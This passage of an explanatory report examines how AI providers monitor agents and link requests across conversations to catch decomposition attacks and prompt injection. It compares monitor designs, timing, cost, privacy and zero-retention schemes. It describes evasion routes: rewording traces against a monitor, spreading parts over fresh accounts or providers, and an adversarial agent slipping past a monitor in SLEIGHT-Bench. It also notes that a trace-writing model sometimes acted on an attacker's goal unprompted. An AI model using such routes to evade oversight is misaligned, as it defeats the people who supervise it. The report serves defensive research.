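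| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | Agent's current action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 |
| Full history | Purpose of all the requests together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 |
| Full history | Agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 |
| Quotations it selects from the history | Agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 |

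The monitor that judged purpose from the full history missed about 4% of the harmful traces, while the monitor that read only the current message missed 22%. Their AUCs were closer, at 0.96 and 0.90. Across the nine monitor models that ran both configurations, the history raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. Mixing in unrelated requests hardly helped the attacker. With Gemma as the monitor, it changed AUC by at most 0.012 and lowered recall by one to five points.

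Judging purpose was nearly useless against prompt injection. Every trace in that test contains the planted instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to judge the agent's actions. A provider that wants one monitor for both threats would do better with one that judges actions, whose AUC on split tasks would be less than 0.01 below that of one that judges purpose.

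Rescoring doesn't always work this well. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, monitors of this general kind caught 12% of attacks and flagged 15% of clean conversations. Half of those tests used a keyword scorer, which would miss a paraphrase.

### What a single message gives away

The monitor without access to the user's requests or the agent's earlier actions still had a surprisingly high AUC of 0.90. If every step of a divided task looked like ordinary work, its AUC would be close to 0.5.

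Many of these tasks must therefore contain an action that looks harmful by itself, and the benchmark's labels support this. Claude Opus 5 read the 1,164 harmful traces without being told the attacker's goal. It found at least one concretely harmful action, such as entering an account without permission, in 1,059 of them. The user never states the goal in these attacks, but most of them don't meet the compositional argument's requirement that an innocent person might have sent each part.

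An agent's actions can also reveal more than the wording of a request. Llama Guard 4 let through about 97% of the parts in DecompBench, where it read each request alone. In the Oxford test, it read the whole conversation, including the agent's side, and had an AUC of 0.91. The two tests used different tasks, so the extra context may not explain all of the improvement.

Some of this visible harm may come from how Pramod and colleagues made the traces. They showed Gemma the attacker's goal while it wrote the agent's messages, so that it would interpret vague requests as the attacker meant them. They acknowledge that Gemma sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked for it.

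As a check, they regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing Gemma the goal. The monitor that judges purpose from the full history flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. But 34 of its 40 first flags fell on the user's requests, which were identical in both versions, so the check is weak evidence about the monitor that reads only the agent's messages, which would benefit most from a leaked goal. An agent that didn't know the goal might write blander messages, and then the history would matter more than it did here.

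### Early flags and late flags

A flag can come too late to help, because nobody can recall data an agent has already sent to an attacker. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

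In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email near the beginning. An unsent email harms nobody, so the window opens only at message 25, when the agent commits to sending it to a company's employees. The window closes at message 68, when the agent sends stolen information to the attacker. This is unusually long, as the median window for split tasks is ten messages.

The monitor that selects quotations did best with Gemma, placing its first flag inside the window in 49.5% of harmful traces. However, the researchers had chosen the threshold that gave the best result on the test itself. The next table gives the percentage of harmful traces by the timing of the first flag, with each threshold fixed beforehand on a separate set of harmless traces.

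| Monitor | Before the window | Inside the window | After the window | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
| Full history, judging purpose | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Full history, judging the current action | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Selected quotations | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as forging a document or compiling a profile of a private person. Two fell on actions that were already harmful, so the label was probably late. The remaining one had no harmful content behind it.

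This makes the timing scores understate how useful the monitors are for catching misuse. A monitor that flags someone forging a document gives a useful warning before the attacker has done the damage. Early flags are a bigger problem if each one automatically stops the agent, because the monitor then interrupts work based on weaker evidence.

The monitor that judges purpose also scores lower because of how the window is defined. The window can open only on a message from the agent, but the monitor often flags the user's request one message before the agent acts on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best share inside the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

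The labels for where each window opens are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 assigned them, and when GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same traces, it chose the same message in 27. The median window is ten messages long, so a difference of a few messages can determine whether a flag counts.

### When the agent refuses

The researchers also tested whether monitors respond to what an agent does or only to what the user seems to want. They copied 548 harmful traces up to the point where the agent first committed to something harmful, then had the agent refuse instead.

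With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refused runs on most models. The full-history monitor that judges purpose flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models that could meet the 10% limit. On all but the smallest model, it gave the refusal message itself an average suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. The refusals mention a concern such as fraud, which the monitor apparently treats as confirmation of malicious intent.

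For the monitors that judge actions, this mostly measures the early-flag problem again, because each refused run is identical to its harmful original up to the refusal, and the researchers reused the original's scores for that part.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never carried out the harm. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to stop an agent, since the agent had already stopped. But the user still sent a series of requests with a harmful goal, and a provider deciding whether to review the account would probably want to know that.

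### A hundred harmful conversations in a million

A limit of 10% false positives is very generous. Suppose a provider runs a monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful:

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.10 = 99,990

About one flag in 1,050 is correct. If a person spent five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

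For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless conversation in 10,500. The Oxford monitors' rates were far higher. With Gemma, the researchers tried to limit false positives to 2% for three of the four main monitors (all but the one that selects quotations), on both split tasks and prompt injection. In five of those six combinations, no threshold met the limit. The monitors gave the top suspicion score to so many harmless traces that flagging only traces with that score still exceeded 2%.

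The benchmark is also too small to confirm a rate that low, because it used 525 harmless traces to measure false positives on split tasks. Even if a monitor had flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 6,000 false flags in a million conversations.

All the harmless traces were multi-step agent tasks, so the false-positive rate would probably be lower on everyday questions, though it could be higher for professional security testers.

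A provider could still use such a monitor to choose conversations for a closer check. If that check had 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the flagged conversations, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes the closer check doesn't repeat the monitor's mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models.

### What repeated monitoring costs

A monitor that checks only the current message reads each message once. If it checks the whole conversation after every new message, it rereads all the earlier ones each time, so the total text it processes grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

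The next table shows this for a conversation in which all messages are equally long and the agent writes every second one. The unit of reading is one message length, so rereading a ten-message history counts as ten.

| Monitor | Calls, 30 messages | Reading, 30 messages | Reading, 60 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Full history, judging the current action | 15 | 240 | 930 |
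| Full history, judging purpose | 30 | 465 | 1,830 |
| Selected quotations | 30 | 240, plus the quotations | 930, plus the quotations |

The monitor that judges purpose runs after every message, including the user's requests and the tool results. The monitor that selects quotations needs two calls for each message from the agent, one to select the quotations and one to score them. The harmful traces averaged about 30 messages in the main version and 42 with harmless requests mixed in, so the 30-message column is realistic for this benchmark. Agents that work for a whole day would produce much longer histories.

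Using a small model can make monitoring cheaper. On split tasks, Qwen3.5 2B reached an AUC of 0.94 when it judged purpose from the full history, only 0.02 below the much larger Gemma. It did worse on prompt injection, scoring 0.81 when it judged the agent's current action, compared with Gemma's 0.985.

Asking monitors to reason more helped much less. Pramod and colleagues compared four kinds of monitor prompt with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, the monitor on Qwen3.6 27B wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and AUC fell slightly for all four prompts. On Gemma, AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04, and the monitor wrote at least 49 times as much text in the cases where the researchers measured it.

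### An attacker who adapts

The main results come from fixed traces, in which no one reacts to the monitor. In a small experiment, Gemma tried to disguise 40 harmful traces that the monitor had already caught. It could reword what the agent said about its actions, and it had up to five attempts at each trace, with the monitor's reasons as feedback. It succeeded on one of the 40 against the full-history monitor that judges actions, with the threshold set for 10% false positives.

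That is a weak attack, because it left the user's requests and the agent's actions unchanged. A real attacker writes the requests and could look for a way to split the task that makes each action seem more ordinary. Gemma had also written the original traces, so the attacker and the agent shared much the same style.

Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent is the adversary and chooses its own actions. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, set to a 1% false-positive rate, missed 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in every one of ten trials. An attacker who has to work through an agent controls less than an adversarial agent does, but much more than the wording Gemma could change. The attacker could also open a new conversation for each part, so even a full-history monitor would have only one request to read.

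## Tests of defences that link requests across conversations and accounts

The user who wanted to follow someone home could ask about the workplace, the closing time and the streets in three separate conversations, each of which would look ordinary. The provider can connect the questions only if it knows that one person sent all three and has kept some record of the first two.

To know who sent the requests, a provider needs an identifier that lasts from one conversation to the next, usually an account. Choosing what to store is harder. The full text of requests and answers lets an investigator check whether a suspicion is justified, but it is the most intrusive thing to store. A classifier's score for each request takes almost no space and reveals little about the user, but three low scores can't show that the questions were all about the same person's journey home. Summaries fall between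 the two. The provider also has to decide how long to keep these records, since it can't connect a new request to one it has deleted.

### A window or a buffer

Brown and colleagues tested defences that track each user across conversations. They describe these as the first such tests for language models. In their setup, the provider can trace every request to the account that sent it, and tries to flag an attacker before the task is complete. It stops answering any user it flags.

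The simplest defence tested gives a classifier a window of the user's latest requests. The window has to be shorter than 100 requests because the classifier can't process more text than that. The defence worked well when about half of the attacker's requests were harmful. It did badly when the attacker sent many more harmless ones, because these pushed the earlier, harmful requests out of the window.

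Their other defence keeps a buffer of up to 30 requests per user, choosing the most suspicious rather than the most recent. The version of Llama Guard they had retrained for single prompts scores each request, and the highest-scoring ones stay. Each time the user sends a new request, a classifier reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious request, and labels the user harmful or benign.

The researchers simulated each user by drawing 10 to 400 prompts. Honest users had only harmless prompts, while attackers had a mixture.

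| Classifier | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The two columns measure different tasks, sorting prompts and sorting users, and neither scores the window. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but gained five times as much from the buffer. Brown and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making better use of the material they are given. That seems right, since recognising a pattern across 30 requests takes more reasoning than grading one.

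Precision, the share of flags that are correct, still fell with every classifier as harmless requests came to make up most of the attackers' histories, but it fell less with the buffer than with the alternatives.

An invented case shows why. An attacker sends 20 harmful requests, spread evenly among harmless ones. The scorer gives a high mark to half of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and breaks ties at random. The table gives the average number of harmful requests that each defence would have at the end.

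| Requests in the whole history | Harmful requests in the last 100 | Harmful requests in a buffer of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 400 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

As the number of requests grows from 100 to 400, the window loses three quarters of its evidence and the buffer loses about a sixth. Every new request pushes an old one out of a full window, but it enters a full buffer only if it looks at least as suspicious as something already there. Eventually, enough harmless requests meet that condition that they can displace the attacker's. After 4,000 requests, about 200 harmless ones have high suspicion scores, along with ten of the attacker's, and the buffer has only 30 places.

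Honest users' buffers also fill with high-marked requests over time. Under the same assumptions, someone who has sent 400 harmless requests has 20 with high marks, and after 4,000 the buffer contains only high-marked requests. The classifier then has to distinguish the honest user's alarming requests from an attacker's by judging whether they combine into something harmful, which is hard if the honest user is a toxicologist.

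The buffer also has a weakness that no larger classifier can fix. The scorer rates each request on its own, so the buffer is no more likely to keep a part that an innocent person might have sent than any other harmless request. The buffer therefore works best against attackers whose parts look slightly suspicious. Many parts in this study probably did, since GPT-5 refused about half of those it received.

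The buffer takes fairly little compute to run. By a user's 400th request, a monitor that reread the entire history each time would have read 80,200 requests' worth of text, while one with a buffer of 30 would have read about 11,600.

### Summaries of summaries

A provider can shorten every request instead of choosing which ones to discard. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. One reason was to detect click farms, which defraud advertisers with fake clicks. A request to click a button could come from a click farm or from someone testing a website, and only the pattern across many requests distinguishes the two.

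*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarizes conversations in two stages. First, a model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, recording the user's apparent intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the language. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, fit into a single context window, so a model can read them together and write a report on how the person uses the product. The report includes an analysis of possible harms, a harm rating and references to particular exchanges. If the rating is high enough, a human reviewer reads the report, then the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, before Anthropic warns or bans anyone.

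Summarising 400 Claude.ai exchanges in 300 tokens each would cut the text from about 8 million tokens to 120,000, assuming the exchanges were as long as the average one in Anthropic's filter tests.

Unlike a buffer, a summary report also includes a few lines on exchanges that look harmless, so a model can connect them with others later. But the summariser has to predict which details will matter. A street name, for example, might seem irrelevant in one conversation but turn out to link it to two others.

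Anthropic staff compared the summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. These are good results for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though a rater who reads one exchange can't know which omitted detail would have mattered in combination with other exchanges. The staff also measured precision and recall for the reports on users, but Sumers and colleagues give no figures, saying only that the reports were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns".

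The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically mentioned them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse it had found was a small amount of advertising spam. There may have been no carefully divided attacks to find, so this result is little evidence of how well the system would detect one.

### Keeping the history in the customer's cloud

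Summaries and buffers both require the provider to keep some data from earlier requests, which some business customers' contracts forbid. Under these "zero data retention" contracts, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, but not the text that was classified.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to require 30 days of storage for prompts and answers from its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can look across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from the company's September threat report in which an AI agent gave attack tasks against about 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen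 credentials from one session to the next. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, because a safeguard that screened single requests could not draw on earlier sessions.

Many customers in regulated industries found the new rule hard to accept. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company announced an alternative in September 2026 and restored zero retention for eligible customers until it was ready. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, dates the start of the public beta to 23 November. In its fullest form, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works as follows:

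1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers.
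4. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

No one at Anthropic or the cloud company reads the conversations. Customers can choose the storage, key and review options separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

The announcement gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and neither do Pogorelec's and Abdullahi's reports on the beta. It also doesn't specify the length of the rolling window or whether the system keeps anything from older traffic. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that these details could matter a good deal. Harmless requests can't fill up a window measured in days, as they can one measured in requests, but a slow project can still last longer than the window.

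Anthropic's closest published figures are for single conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its answers, and gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Misuse that both the method and the classifier missed doesn't lower these percentages. The explanations might help link conversations, but these figures don't measure that.

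OpenAI announced a similar system before Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related exchanges while the content stays with the customer or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The announcement gives no performance figures either.

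Sending the flag to the customer is risky because the customer may be the attacker. A bank that learns its credentials were stolen wants the misuse to stop as much as Anthropic does. But a front company would learn from the flag that its requests had attracted attention, and nobody at Anthropic would read the transcripts to check its explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which reduces the risk. OpenAI can also act on its signal without the customer's cooperation.

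### Requests that no single history contains

All of these systems work best when the parts arrive under one account. The developer behind ScopeCreep used a new account for each conversation, and the Iranian user in Anthropic's report had free accounts under 16 one-person organisations. A separate buffer for each account would have held very little of either user's activity.

A provider can look for similar activity across accounts without knowing who owns them. Anthropic's Clio system summarises conversations from many users and groups them by similarity, and *Clio* (2024) reports that it helped find coordinated misuse that was invisible in individual conversations. This should work well when many accounts send nearly the same thing, as spammers do. But the parts of a divided task may have little in common, since one could be about file formats and the next about email.

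Identity checks address the problem more directly by making each extra account harder to get. Brown and colleagues cite the American and European rules that require banks to verify their customers. If opening an account took a passport or a company registration, an attacker who wanted 16 accounts would need 16 convincing identities, or would have to open them all under one identity that the provider could recognise. But a check when an account opens doesn't stop an attacker who later gets in with stolen credentials. Identity checks also take away honest users' anonymity, which some have good reasons to want, and exclude people who lack the right documents. No published test shows how much identity checks reduce decomposition attacks.

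If an attacker spreads the parts over several providers, no provider has the whole history. The usual proposal is to share threat information. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and it hopes its published cases will help other developers recognise the same patterns.

Published cases describe attack methods, often months after the event, and can help other companies improve their classifiers. To connect one person's requests during an attack, companies would have to share more specific information, such as account details, payment records or the requests themselves. That information would be about people they only suspect, and someone wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several.

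If the attacker runs part of the task on a downloaded model, no provider can record that part or share the record. The remaining option is to limit the help available from the strong model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance institute GovAI, treats monitoring and this kind of access control as the two main safeguards for deployed models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such a block doesn't depend on recognising a request's purpose or linking it to other requests, so it works equally well however many accounts an attacker uses, provided that the parts are recognisably about biology. It also hinders biologists, though providers can reduce this problem by giving vetted people more access. Google Cloud, which also sells access to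 Claude, mentions a Cyber Verification Program for Claude models in its terms. Vetting brings back the weaknesses of identity checks, but for a much smaller group of people.

As open models improve, withholding help from them achieves less. In the text experiments, Qwen3 235B already gained nothing from GPT-5's help, and no record kept by OpenAI would have changed what Qwen3 could do alone.

### The privacy objection

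A provider has to keep records on all its other users to find a few attackers. For Anthropic's business customers, those records can include privileged legal material, unpublished financial information and reports on drug safety. Until the provider deletes this text, it can leak, a court can demand it, and a curious employee can read it.

One reply is that a provider can keep the history briefly and restrict who reads it. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless the law requires the company to keep it or an automated system has flagged it. Among honest users, those whose work looks suspicious are therefore the most likely to have it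 read by a stranger and stored for longer.

Another reply is to store less. A buffer holds 30 requests instead of 400, but these are the 30 that look most suspicious, so they might be the ones that would most interest a thief or a prosecutor. Summaries remove most of the text but not necessarily the sensitive information. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original conversations, which suggests it doesn't regard summarising as a way to make data anonymous.

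Leaving the data with the customer is a stronger answer, because the provider's staff then have no access to it. Customers still have to trust the design. The Next Web pointed out in August (*OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*) that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim until the company published its technical paper, planned for September. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that such a system is entirely feasible and the difficulty is verifying it. Gogia also noted that customers take over the work of investigating. That may suit a large bank better than a firm with no security team.

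These designs don't benefit individual users. Anthropic already stores conversations from its consumer plans, and OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts. Individuals can hardly be left to investigate flags about their own conduct, so the same arrangement seems unlikely to work for them.

Privacy protections also don't prevent false accusations. With a 1% false-positive rate per conversation and independent errors, an honest user would have about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 conversations. A provider that acted on any single flag would eventually suspect most of its regular users. The provider has to weigh flags against the length of a user's history, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained how its new system does this.

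Linking accounts can also draw in people who did nothing wrong. For example, most of the accounts that Anthropic connected to the Russian drone team were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic doesn't say that it punished their owners, but its *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation.

Human review should catch some of these mistakes, and Anthropic cites clearing false positives as one reason for it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff do the review, and they know better than Anthropic whether a colleague had permission to test a server. OpenAI lets customers appeal its decisions and submit supporting information. Its staff otherwise receive only a category and a severity, so a customer who wants to prove its requests were innocent may have to hand over some of the text the system was built to keep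 private.
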